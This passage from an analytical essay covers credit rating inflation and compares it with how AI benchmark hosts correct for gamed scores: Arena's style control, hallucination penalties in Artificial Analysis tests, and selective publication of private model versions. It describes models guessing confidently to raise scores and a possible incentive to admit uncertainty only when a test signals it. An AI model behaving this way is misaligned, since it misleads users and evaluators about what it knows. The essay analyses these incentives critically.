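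Real agencies use much of the same information, so their errors are correlated. If the correlation between two agencies' errors is 0.75, the bias from choosing the better rating is 0.28 notch, half what it would be if the errors were independent. Bonds that are harder to judge produce larger errors, and doubling the typical error doubles the bias. The economists Skreta and Veldkamp used this point in 2009 to explain why serious rating inflation had appeared only recently, although issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s. When securities were simple, agencies mostly agreed, so an issuer gained little by shopping. As securities became more complex, the ratings diverged and the highest one became more misleading.

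Investors could correct for the bias in a rating if they knew how many agencies the issuer had approached, but they usually don't. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, quote Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's Investors Service, who acknowledged "a lot of rating shopping" and said that the market didn't know which agencies had seen a deal but not been hired to rate it. Capital rules can't correct for the bias because they are based on the published rating alone.

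Agencies can also soften their standards to win issuers' business. In Bolton and colleagues' model, an agency assesses an investment and shows the issuer a proposed rating. The issuer pays only if it wants the rating published. The agency may therefore earn nothing if it reports honestly on a bad investment. If it gives a flattering rating instead, it earns the fee but damages its reputation if the investment defaults.

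Suppose an inflated rating earns an agency $1 million but carries a 10 percent chance of a default that would cost the agency $15 million in future business. The expected loss is $1.5 million, so the agency makes more money by rating honestly. If a new competitor takes half of the agency's future business, the expected loss falls to $750,000 and inflating the rating becomes profitable. A boom that halves the chance of default has the same effect.

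Bolton and colleagues found that agencies are most likely to inflate ratings in booms, for important customers, and when many investors take ratings on trust. They also found that one agency can serve the market better than two. Investors would learn more from two opinions if they saw both, but an issuer can replace an unfavorable first opinion with a second one.

Either mechanism can ruin the public rating described earlier. That rating makes care profitable only if it moves enough sales from careless companies to careful ones, and it moves none if careless companies can get the top rating too.

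### When issuers began to pay and Fitch grew

Moody's began charging bond issuers four years before S&P did, which created something close to an experiment. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers in July 1974, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared.

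S&P's average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, which saved an issuer roughly 0.1 percentage point in interest, or $51,000 a year at 1974 prices. Because the increase was measured against Moody's ratings, a general change in the economy or in regulation cannot easily explain it. The comparison alone does not prove that S&P became less accurate, since S&P might have been too strict before. But its ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better grade, which suggests that the conflict of interest led to the increase.

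Becker and Milbourn studied how competition among rating agencies affected their ratings. Moody's and S&P had long dominated corporate bond ratings, until a third agency, Fitch, grew through mergers and acquisitions. In the median industry, Fitch's share of ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could test whether the two older agencies' ratings changed more where Fitch gained more share.

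When Fitch's market share rose by 14 percentage points, the older agencies' ratings of companies rose by the equivalent of one company in five moving up a notch. When Becker and Milbourn compared each company only with itself over time, the estimate fell to about one in nine and was less certain. The effect was larger for companies with more debt, which had more to gain from a good rating. Ratings also predicted bond yields less accurately as Fitch's share grew.

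The clearest decline was in how well ratings predicted default. Where Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade, compared with only 2.2 times where Fitch's share was high. These ratios come from one version of the analysis and rest on roughly 190 defaults, so the direction of the difference is more certain than the exact numbers.

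Ratings shopping cannot explain this pattern, because Moody's and S&P rate essentially all corporate bonds sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays. An issuer can add a rating from Fitch but can't suppress the other two. Becker and Milbourn think competition reduced the future profits that made a good reputation worth protecting. They found that accounting figures predicted defaults just as well in the industries where Fitch gained ground, which suggests that companies there were no harder to judge. Their results also held when they estimated Fitch's growth from its 1995 position alone.

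The agencies have long replied that their reputation keeps them honest. S&P told an analyst in 2007 that "reputation is more important than revenues", and some research supports this. Covitz and Harrison, whose work Becker and Milbourn cite, studied Moody's and S&P from 1997 to 2002 and found that concern for reputation outweighed the conflict of interest. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examined Fitch's growth, accounting differently for unobserved differences between industries, and found no evidence that this growth had inflated ratings. Competition may even have helped when agencies rated insurance companies, where S&P's challenge to the established agency, A.M. Best, made ratings more informative.

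The findings on corporate bonds are therefore disputed, but some are compatible. Covitz and Harrison's data come mostly from years when Fitch was still small in many industries, and Becker and Milbourn conclude that reputation works best when competition is modest. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, a later study of government debt, found that between 2000 and 2016, S&P's and Moody's ratings rose after Fitch gained market share but fell after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained it.

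### Mortgage securities before 2008

Reputation offered less protection in the market for structured products. To make one, a bank pools thousands of mortgages or other loans and divides the payments into slices called tranches. The lowest tranche absorbs the first losses, which protects those above it, so a pool of risky mortgages can yield a large AAA tranche. The rating depends on how much protection the agency's model requires.

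Issuers could shop for ratings of structured products far more easily than for ratings of ordinary bonds. A company that sells bonds to the public has to publish its accounts, but the bank that assembled a structured product could withhold loan details from any agency it had not hired. The agencies also depended on very few customers. According to SEC figures that Bolton and colleagues cite, 12 banks and other firms arranged about 80 percent of a sample of deals built from subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with poor credit. An agency that lost one of these customers lost many deals. Moody's profits tripled between 2002 and 2006. In 2007, an analyst at a leading agency wrote in an email that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it".

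For mortgage securities issued between 2001 and 2007, Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery compared the share of each deal that received high ratings with the risk of the underlying mortgages. Riskier pools received smaller highly rated shares, so the ratings were informative. But for mortgages of the same risk, rating standards declined between early 2005 and mid-2007, around the peak of the market. Bolton and colleagues' model predicts such a decline during a boom, though overoptimism about house prices could have caused some of it.

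Another study that Bolton and colleagues cite, by Griffin and Tang, found more direct signs of leniency. Agencies often adjusted their models' results before rating structured products, and tended to adjust them upward. Honest mistakes in the models would not explain why the agencies' adjustments mostly favored issuers.

These ratings also affected competition among mortgage lenders. A lender that checked borrowers' incomes had higher costs and turned away more customers than one that didn't. If both lenders' mortgages could end up in AAA securities, investors had little reason to pay more for the careful lender's. The agencies thus helped careless lenders compete, and many of the AAA securities collapsed in 2007 and 2008.

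### Attempts at reform

In 2008, New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, and the three largest agencies agreed that issuers would pay for a rating up front, whatever the result. In Bolton and colleagues' model, this removes the agency's reason to inflate ratings, because it no longer earns more for a favorable one. But the issuer can still pay three agencies and publish only the best rating. In the model, also publishing every rating that an issuer commissions would eliminate the bias in the table above. However, an agency that has already received its fee may put less effort into the assessment, so someone has to supervise its methods.

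The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American response to the financial crisis, set up an office in the SEC to examine the rating agencies every year and required them to disclose more about their methods and past accuracy. It also required federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their regulations, so that a rating's value would depend only on investors' judgment of it.

In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Senator Al Franken that would have gone further, creating a board to assign an agency to each new structured product. Issuers would still have paid for ratings but could not have chosen who gave the first one, so an agency would have gained nothing by being lenient. Opponents objected that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to improve, and that investors might mistake an assigned rating for a government endorsement. The board would also have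 needed to judge the agencies' accuracy, although defaults can take years to appear.

Congress replaced the amendment with an order for the SEC to study the idea. The SEC's December 2012 report did not endorse any assignment system but proposed a roundtable, which took place the following May. The SEC never adopted the plan. The objections had some merit, but the existing system already gave agencies little reason to improve and led investors to trust ratings too much.

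The European Union has required agencies to register since 2009, and a single EU authority has supervised them since 2011. Rules adopted in 2013 made agencies liable to investors for serious misconduct. They also required issuers of structured products to obtain two ratings from different agencies, and asked issuers that hire several agencies to consider a small one. A second rating helps only if the issuer can't choose which two to publish. If an issuer consults three agencies and publishes the best two ratings, their average is still 0.42 notch too high, and consulting a fourth agency raises the bias to 0.66. Encouraging issuers to consider small agencies could therefore undo part of the benefit of the second rating.

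Supervision seems to have had some effect. The study of governments' debt found that greater regulatory pressure weakened any tendency to inflate ratings for market share. But some conflicts remain. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* notes that American law severely restricts what else auditors may sell to the companies they audit, while Moody's earned $1.2 billion from services other than ratings in 2015, compared with $2.3 billion from ratings.

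Having investors pay for ratings again would not necessarily solve the problem either. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, argues that removing the incentive to inflate ratings would not by itself make agencies accurate. Investors who already own a bond also do not want it downgraded. Research described in *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) suggests that investor-paid ratings can favor the paying clients' positions, though less so when a company's other investors are sophisticated.

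### Private ratings of insurers' bonds

Dodd-Frank ordered only federal agencies to remove ratings from their regulations, but state governments regulate U.S. insurance. State regulators coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which in 2004 exempted most rated bonds from its own review. For those bonds, the NAIC converts the credit rating directly into the grade that determines how much capital an insurer must hold.

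Insurers have increasingly met this requirement with private letter ratings, which only the issuer and selected investors can see. US life insurers' holdings of privately rated assets grew from $46 billion to $481 billion, and from 1.5 to 12 percent of their bond portfolios, according to Institutional Investor. The Financial Times' *Are insurers becoming dangerously addicted to private credit ratings?* dates this growth from 2018 and puts the share at 36 percent for one insurer, Everlake. SFA's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025) reports from SEC data that small and mid-sized agencies issue more than 80 percent of the private ratings that insurers use.

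Insurers say they use private ratings to keep borrowers' information confidential. *Market Knows Best* (Drexler and Polacek 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, tests this explanation. In 2017, the NAIC proposed replacing its six broad grades with 20 narrower ones, which took effect in 2021. Under the old system, a bond rated A− needed no more capital than one rated AAA. Under the new one, each notch could change the requirement, so inflating a rating slightly became more valuable. If insurers only wanted confidentiality, the reform should not have affected their use of private ratings. But those facing the largest increases in required capital turned to private ratings more than other insurers.

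Drexler and Polacek then compared about 10,000 privately rated securities with about 76,000 publicly rated ones that insurers bought between 2020 and 2025. The private ones yielded 1.26 percentage points more. Part of that difference compensated buyers for the securities being hard to sell, which a credit rating does not measure. To isolate rating inflation, they looked at how often the bonds defaulted. Private ratings were about one notch too high overall, and three notches too high among investment-grade bonds.

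Other estimates are broadly similar. The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds* reported in June 2026 that Xuelin Li, Sangmin Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi of Columbia Business School had found private ratings two to three notches higher than public ones for the same risk of impairment, meaning a serious loss of value. The NAIC looked at 109 securities that moved from its own grades to private ratings in 2023. Nearly all received better grades, by an average of 2.74 notches, and the gap was 3.01 notches at small agencies but 1.9 at large ones, according to The DESK's *Rules & Ratings*. That average probably exaggerates the typical inflation, because insurers had most reason to replace the grades they thought too harsh, though replacing them is also a form of ratings shopping.

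KBRA, an agency that issues many private ratings, disputes the Columbia study. Its analysts Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026) object that the study used a small sample for comparison, and that lowering every private rating by two notches would treat very different bonds alike. The second objection is fair, since an average cannot show which ratings are wrong. However, KBRA has an obvious interest in the outcome, and the Chicago study reached a conclusion similar to the Columbia study's by a different method. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, had also warned in October 2025 that insurers' private ratings may have been systematically inflated (Harris and Healy, 2025, *BIS flags risk of inflated private loan credit ratings*).

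The NAIC has given itself the power to overrule ratings. KBRA's *Private Credit* says that the planned start in January 2026 slipped, but minutes from the NAIC's summer meeting record that the system is operational. Reviewers request documents, make their own assessment and discuss it with the insurer. According to an NAIC brief, they can ask for a rating to be removed only if it differs from their own by at least three notches. A bond that deserves BB+, the highest junk rating, could therefore keep a private rating of BBB, which is two notches higher and within investment grade. The rule may catch the worst cases, but if private ratings are typically one notch too high, it won't correct most of the inflation.

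In September 2026, the NAIC defended its supervision of insurers' private investments in a reply to Senator Elizabeth Warren (Claims Journal, *Insurance Regulators Defend State-Led Model in Reply to Warren*, 2026). *NAIC targets $1.2 trillion in insurer private credit with tighter solvency rules* (Rodriguez, 2026) described new checks on ratings, valuations and offshore reinsurance.

According to Drexler and Polacek, the insurers pay for these private ratings. Insurers are investors, and investors were the customers who once kept S&P stricter than Moody's. But these ratings also affect the insurers themselves, because they determine how much capital the regulator requires. The effect of adding an agency therefore depends on whether the party that chooses and pays it gains from a lenient rating. If so, a new agency gives that party another chance to get one.

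Competition can improve judgments when the people who use them also pay for them. Becker and Milbourn point to research showing that stock analysts' forecasts improved with competition. Investors pay for those forecasts indirectly and soon learn which analysts were wrong, whereas a bond may not mature for 20 years. AI developers that hired their own safety auditors would be more like bond issuers, especially if the dangers took years to appear. Having more auditors to choose from could then make it easier for developers to avoid a strict one.

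## Benchmark hosts: correcting scores so that a cheap advantage stops paying

Benchmark hosts grade AI models for buyers much as rating agencies grade bonds for investors. Competition pushed the agencies toward leniency, but two benchmark hosts have changed their scoring to reduce the benefit of an easy way to gain points. Arena (formerly LMArena) adjusts its ranking for writing style, and the testing company Artificial Analysis penalizes wrong guesses. Both changes closely parallel loudness normalization, because every model stays in the ranking and only its score changes.

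A developer can raise its model's scores through long answers or guessing without building a better model. Although neither practice cuts corners on safety testing, rivals then have a reason to do the same, and users end up reading padded answers and checking invented facts.

### Long answers on Chatbot Arena

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, which later became LMArena, voted between two anonymous answers and tended to choose long ones with headings, bold text and lists. A developer could therefore climb the ranking by training its model to write more. LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, introduced a correction called style control in its August 2024 post *Does style matter?*

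The ordinary ranking uses a statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every AI model a strength β and estimates the chance that model A beats model B as

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e^−(β_A − β_B)).

If the two models have equal strengths, each has a 50 percent chance of winning a vote. If A's strength is 0.4 higher, A should win about 60 percent of the votes. Logistic regression finds the strengths that best fit all the votes on the site.

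Style control adds a term for each feature of style:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)).

Each z is the difference between the two answers in one feature, and each γ is that feature's effect on the vote. The four features are an answer's length and its numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. LMSYS divides each difference by the total for both answers. Twenty extra tokens (the word fragments in which AI models process text) therefore give a value of 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520. LMSYS then puts the features on a common scale so that it can compare their effects.

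The computer estimates each model's strength and the style effects together, but the corrected ranking uses only the strengths. If people vote for a model because its answers are long, the length term accounts for those votes, so the model's estimated strength doesn't rise.

Length mattered far more than formatting. Its coefficient was 0.249, so an answer longer by one unit on the common scale had a 56 percent chance of beating an otherwise equal one. The coefficients for lists, headings and bold text were only 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019. When LMSYS left length out of the calculation, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, which suggests that people liked lists mostly because answers with lists are longer.

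Suppose two models are equally good, but one usually writes answers one unit longer. The ordinary ranking would put the strength of the model with longer answers about 0.25 higher, and the corrected ranking would show a tie. LMSYS could make this correction using votes that people had already cast. Developers didn't have to agree to it or submit anything new, just as record companies don't have to deliver a new master when Spotify turns down a loud one.

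### Which models rose and fell

The table shows how style control changed the ranks of some well-known models, overall and on a set of harder questions. Models can share a rank.

| Model | Overall, before | Overall, after | Hard questions, before | Hard questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
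| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 | 14 | 7 |
| Grok-2 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 | 5 | 13 |

GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, two small models that had been level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the overall ranking, fell the most. Anthropic's Claude models gained. The top model kept its place, so style alone did not explain its lead. Llama 3.1 405B rose one place on the hard questions and none overall, according to LMSYS's own figures, though LMSYS wrote that it too rose substantially.

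The results depend on what the host counts as style. Claude 3 Opus would have risen to 8th place if LMSYS had corrected only for formatting, and to 14th if it had corrected only for length. One version of Gemini 1.5 Pro would have fallen from 10th to 13th with only the formatting correction and risen to 8th with only the length correction. With both, it stayed 10th. LMSYS acknowledged that the definition of a distorting factor is "to some extent up to our interpretation". Such choices give a host some power to favor one developer over another, even unintentionally.

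LMSYS also warned that a longer answer may be better. A model that explains its reasoning step by step writes more, and voters may value the explanation. The regression can't fully separate length from quality. Because the strengths already reflect how well each model does on average, the length term depends mainly on votes where a model wrote more than usual compared with its opponent. If models write more on questions they answer well, some of the credit for good answers goes to the length term. A model that gives long, careful explanations could then rank lower than it deserves.

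Spotify can turn a song down by 8 dB without changing anything else about it, but LMSYS can only estimate how much of a model's success comes from style. Its correction may therefore remove too little of the style advantage, or it may also penalize real quality. LMSYS hoped to run randomized trials to measure the effect of length more directly.

### Cheerful answers

By April 2025, LMArena had noticed that newer models seemed more emotionally expressive than older ones. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the correction to emoji count and tone, which an AI model classified on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the new ranking, while Claude 3.7, which wrote more plainly, rose.

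Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64 percent of votes and negative ones in 78 percent. These figures don't adjust for which models wrote the answers, so some of the difference may come from better models writing more positive answers. In the regression, the effects of tone were much smaller than the effect of length. Emoji had almost no effect of their own.

Very negative answers also did surprisingly well, beating neutral ones 54 percent of the time. LMArena's examples may explain why. In the very negative one, a user asks when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, and the model bluntly replies that this never happened and that the question is nonsense. In the negative one, the model criticizes the user's wording and then gets a simple riddle wrong. The tone labels may therefore partly reflect whether an answer is right, and correcting for them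 could remove some of the credit models earn for accuracy.

Developers may have turned to cheerfulness because the first correction covered length and formatting but not tone, much as app makers could turn to fingerprinting after Apple withheld the advertising identifier. The timing only weakly supports this explanation. In April 2025 the site's overall ranking did not yet include style control, so developers could still gain from long answers and had little need for a substitute. They may instead have found that users liked friendly models.

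LMArena later made style control the default. Until then, developers could still advertise their place in the uncorrected ranking, which limited the correction's coverage. LMArena doesn't appear to have published measurements of whether answers became shorter. The coefficient for length was 0.249 in its first analysis and 0.238 in its second, which shows only that voters' preference for longer answers hardly changed.

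No change to the ranking can stop a developer from winning customers with long answers if customers prefer them. But every extra token uses computing power, which costs the developer money, so developers could shorten their answers once the ranking stops rewarding length. Style control also doesn't stop developers from privately testing several versions of a model on the site and publishing only the best result.

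### Why tests reward guessing

AI models often state false information with confidence, an error known as hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

Pretraining, when a model learns the patterns of a huge collection of text, is part of the explanation. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out a birthday it hasn't learned. Kalai and colleagues show that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model will probably invent at least a fifth of its answers about birthdays.

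Later training could teach a model to admit that it doesn't know. But developers want their models to do well on popular tests, and most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth gave partial credit, but under its grading guide such an admission might still have scored below a fairly good answer containing false information. Some benchmarks also use an AI grader, which may mark a confident bluff as correct.

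Suppose two developers have equally knowledgeable models, but only one of the models answers "I don't know" when it is unsure. The other model guesses, so it will score higher on nearly every test. The first model's developer therefore has a reason to train it to guess too, although users would be better off if neither model guessed.

Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, so the argument came partly from inside a company that competes on these tests. Kalai and colleagues doubt that new tests for hallucination would solve the problem, because a developer that stopped its model from guessing would gain on one test and lose on all the others. In the terms of the earlier formula, such a test has too little coverage. By contrast, they argue, one new test could discourage models from beginning too many answers with "Certainly", because dropping the word doesn't hurt a model's performance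 elsewhere. They therefore want the hosts of mainstream benchmarks to change their scoring.

### A penalty that makes honesty pay

Kalai and colleagues propose a simple rule. The test sets a confidence threshold t, such as 75 percent. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

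p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Answering has a higher expected score than declining when p/(1 − p) is greater than t/(1 − t), which simplifies to p > t. The best strategy is therefore to answer only when confidence, p, exceeds the threshold, t. The penalty for a wrong answer, t/(1 − t), is 1 point at a threshold of 50 percent, 3 at 75 percent (the paper mistakenly prints 2) and 9 at 90 percent. A threshold of zero means no penalty, as on most current tests.

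Kalai and colleagues also want each question to state its threshold. The right penalty depends on how much harm an error would do, which varies by use, so developers would probably never agree on a single hidden value. If the threshold is in the instructions, a model can adapt to it, and one model can do best at every threshold. The rule still treats all errors alike, as they acknowledge, so a wrong birthday is penalized as heavily as a wrong dose of medicine.

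Artificial Analysis applied a similar rule in November 2025 in its test AA-Omniscience, which had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. In *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), the company argued that tests without a penalty for wrong answers encourage developers to train models that attempt every question. The test instructs models to answer only if they are confident, and the net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. A wrong answer therefore loses as much as a correct answer gains, which makes answering worthwhile above 50 percent confidence.

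Suppose a model knows the answers to 50 out of 100 questions and has a 20 percent chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it guesses, it gets on average 10 more right and 40 wrong.

| | Guesses when unsure | Declines when unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60 | 50 |
| Wrong answers | 40 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 60 | 50 |
| Net score | 20 | 50 |
| Hallucination rate | 100% | 0% |

The guessing model is 10 points ahead on accuracy but 30 points behind on the net score. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. It measures how often the model makes something up when it doesn't know the answer, so even a model that knows a lot can have a high rate.

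Neither measure is enough alone. A model that declined every question would have a net score of 0, which Jackson and colleagues note would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they first tested. In June 2026, the lowest hallucination rate Artificial Analysis recorded was 1 percent, for a tiny model called MiniCPM5-1B. A host that rewarded only a low hallucination rate would encourage developers to build models that answer almost nothing.

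### What the main index rewards

Developers advertise their place in the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis' overall ranking, more than their results on any single test. The company added AA-Omniscience to this index in January 2026, which extended the penalty for guessing much more widely. According to the company's methodology, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10 percent of the index and the hallucination rate, subtracted from 100 percent, counts for another 5, while the net score isn't used. From June until September, the weights were 8 and 4 percent.

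With the numbers from the table, the model that guesses gets 6 index points for accuracy and none for avoiding hallucination. The model that declines gets 5 points for each, or 10 in total. The index therefore rewards honesty in this example, even though accuracy has twice the weight.

The more a model already knows, the more confident it must be for guessing to raise its expected score. Suppose a model knows half of the answers and declines the rest. If it attempts one more question out of 100, it gains 0.1 index points if right and loses 0.1 if wrong, so it should answer when it is more than 50 percent confident. For a model that knows 80 percent of the answers, one error is a larger share of the remaining questions and lowers the index by 0.25 points, so the threshold rises to 71 percent. For a model that knows only 20 percent, the threshold falls to about 38 percent. The index therefore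 penalizes errors more heavily for knowledgeable models, which suits a ranking that people use mostly to compare the best ones.

However, another 10 percent of the index comes from HLE-Diamond, a revised version of the difficult test Humanity's Last Exam, which requires models to state their confidence. The index counts only correct answers. If the example model performs the same way on both tests, the possible results are as follows.

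| | Index points from both tests |
|---|---|
| Guesses on both | 12 |
| Declines on both | 15 |
| Declines on AA-Omniscience, guesses on HLE-Diamond | 16 |

A model that always admits when it is unsure outscores one that always guesses, but the best strategy is to admit it only where errors lose points. A model can detect when it is being tested this way because AA-Omniscience includes an instruction to decline when unsure. Developers therefore have a reason to train models that admit ignorance when told to and guess otherwise. Ordinary users would see little benefit because they rarely add such an instruction.

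Adding a stated penalty to HLE-Diamond too would remove this incentive. Artificial Analysis already does something similar in a separate ranking, the Artificial Analysis Decision Index, where models get multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam and can decline to answer. But few developers are likely to give up points in the main index to do well in a more specialized one.

Penalizing errors would make less sense for some other parts of the index. For example, Artificial Analysis argues that a model's failed attempt at writing new software can still be useful. Programmers can run the code and discover that it doesn't work, whereas someone who asks for a fact often can't tell that the answer is invented.

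Artificial Analysis also uses some harsher rules. In AutomationBench-AA, which makes up 5 percent of the index, models do office tasks in simulated business software. A model that breaks anything it was supposed to leave alone gets no credit for the task, however much of it was finished. In a legal test outside the main index, a model loses all credit for a document if it makes one serious hallucination. Such rules work like exclusion on a small scale, so they can deter carelessness even if the host detects only some of it.

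### Hallucination rates since 2025

Some developers' models now guess far less than they did when the test appeared. The table gives hallucination rates published by Artificial Analysis. Version 1.1 of the test replaced the original in October 2026.

| Model | Developer | Date reported | Version of the test | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | OpenAI | November 2025 | 1 | 81% |
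| Grok 4 | xAI | November 2025 | 1 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | November 2025 | 1 | 88% |
| Grok 4.20 | xAI | April 2026 | 1 | 17% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | September 2026 | 1 | 51% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | September 2026 | 1 | 15% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | October 2026 | 1.1 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | October 2026 | 1.1 | 11% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | November 2026 | 1.1 | 59% |

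Gemini 3 Pro's rate on the original version of the test was 88 percent, and *Gemini 4 Argon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports 15 percent for Argon on the same version. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports 4 percent for Argon, but on a revised test. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, added others, revised those that were ambiguous or wrong, and halved the total to 3,000. It warns that results from the two versions are not directly comparable, so comparing 88 percent with 4 percent could exaggerate Google's improvement.

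Artificial Analysis had also twice replaced the AI model that grades the answers, so even the results on the original version are not perfectly comparable. But a different grader could hardly explain a fall from 88 to 15 percent. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reported that Gemini 3 Pro answered 54 percent of the questions correctly, so the model must have answered about 40 percent wrongly. Argon, Google's new model, answered 50 percent correctly and only about 7 or 8 percent wrongly. By this measure it had no more knowledge than the old model, but it declined to answer much more often when it didn't know.

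This caution helped Argon in the main index. In September, it tied with GPT-6 Astra at 53 points, although Astra was more accurate on AA-Omniscience, at 63 percent. Argon earned about 9.3 index points from the test and Astra about 8.8. Without the penalty for guessing, if accuracy alone had counted for the test's full 15 percent of the index, Argon would have earned 7.5 points and Astra about 9.5, and Astra would have led the index by roughly two and a half points.

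It is harder to show that the penalty changed how Google trained its models, though the timing is consistent with that. Google released Gemini 3 Pro two days after Artificial Analysis announced the test, so it could not have designed the model with the penalty in mind. Gemini 3 Flash followed soon afterward and had a rate of 91 percent, according to TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart*. By the time Argon appeared, the penalty had been part of the main index for eight months.

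But Google also had other reasons to reduce guessing. Its customers don't want invented facts, and a model that works on long tasks without supervision can ruin hours of work by acting on one. Some developers had limited guessing without pressure from this test. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku already had a rate of 26 percent when the test was new. Better training methods may also have made it easier to teach a model when to decline to answer.

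OpenAI faced the same scoring and changed less. The rate at which its models guessed when they didn't know the answer fell from 81 percent for GPT-5 to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra, and was 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The November figure comes from the new version of the test, so it doesn't show that OpenAI's models have started to guess more again. But a year after its own researchers explained the problem, OpenAI still sells a model that guesses more than half the time when it doesn't know.

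The main index gives OpenAI only a modest reason to lower the model's hallucination rate. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second, behind Claude Fable 5.2. If its hallucination rate fell from 59 to 4 percent and its accuracy stayed the same, it would gain 2.75 index points. That is more than its lead of about 2 points over Gemini 4 Carbon, so the penalty can matter in a close contest. But a more cautious model would lose some correct guesses, and OpenAI could gain as many points by improving the model's coding or scientific work.

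## Rankings of AI models: gaming and the place of safety

Benchmark hosts can deduct points that a model gained through padded answers or guessing. It is harder for them to lower a developer's ranking for skipping safety work. Developers already game the rankings, and much safety work takes place before anyone outside the company sees the model.

### Choosing the best of 27

Arena let some developers test many versions of a model under code names, see the scores privately and publish only one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) investigated how common this was, using records of 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers. To find the code-named models, the researchers also collected about 5,800 more votes from the site between January and March 2025. Several of the researchers were not neutral, because they worked at Cohere, a developer that thought the site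 showed its models too rarely.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" counted 27 private versions from Meta in the month before Llama 4's release, or 43 including Arena's separate ranking for images. Google had 10, and university labs had none. Choosing the best of these scores to publish is a form of rating shopping, with votes in place of agencies' ratings. Even if all 27 versions were equally good, the best score would be about two standard errors too high on average.

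Singh and colleagues tried this on the site. They submitted two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, both finalists by Cohere's own measures, scored 1,097 and 1,059, and nine models ranked between them.

LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference between their scores was ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer that publishes only the higher score gets a better rank from that noise.

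The two sides also disagreed about how much a developer could gain by testing many versions. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points, though their summary gives a gain of 100 points from only 10 versions. LMArena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests. That figure implies a standard error of about 5 points, so choosing the best of 27 equal versions would add about 10 points. The margins reported for the identical copies imply a standard error closer to 11 points, and a gain of about 20. A model with a 20-point lead wins only about 53 percent of votes, but a gain of that size can lift it past several rivals where scores are close.

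LMArena was right that new votes soon remove any lucky gain. It also argued that a lasting gain means the developer has found a better model, but the version with the most votes may simply be the one that best suits the site's visitors. Llama 4 Maverick reached second place in April 2025 in a version "optimized for conversationality", which differed from the one users could get, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*.

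Large developers also received more of the site's data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 percent of it from votes involving its models and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 models with downloadable weights together accounted for 29.7 percent. Private versions bring in additional prompts, and Arena showed some models much more often than others. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in 34 percent of the votes, while the startup Reka never exceeded 3.3 percent. LMArena said it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience.

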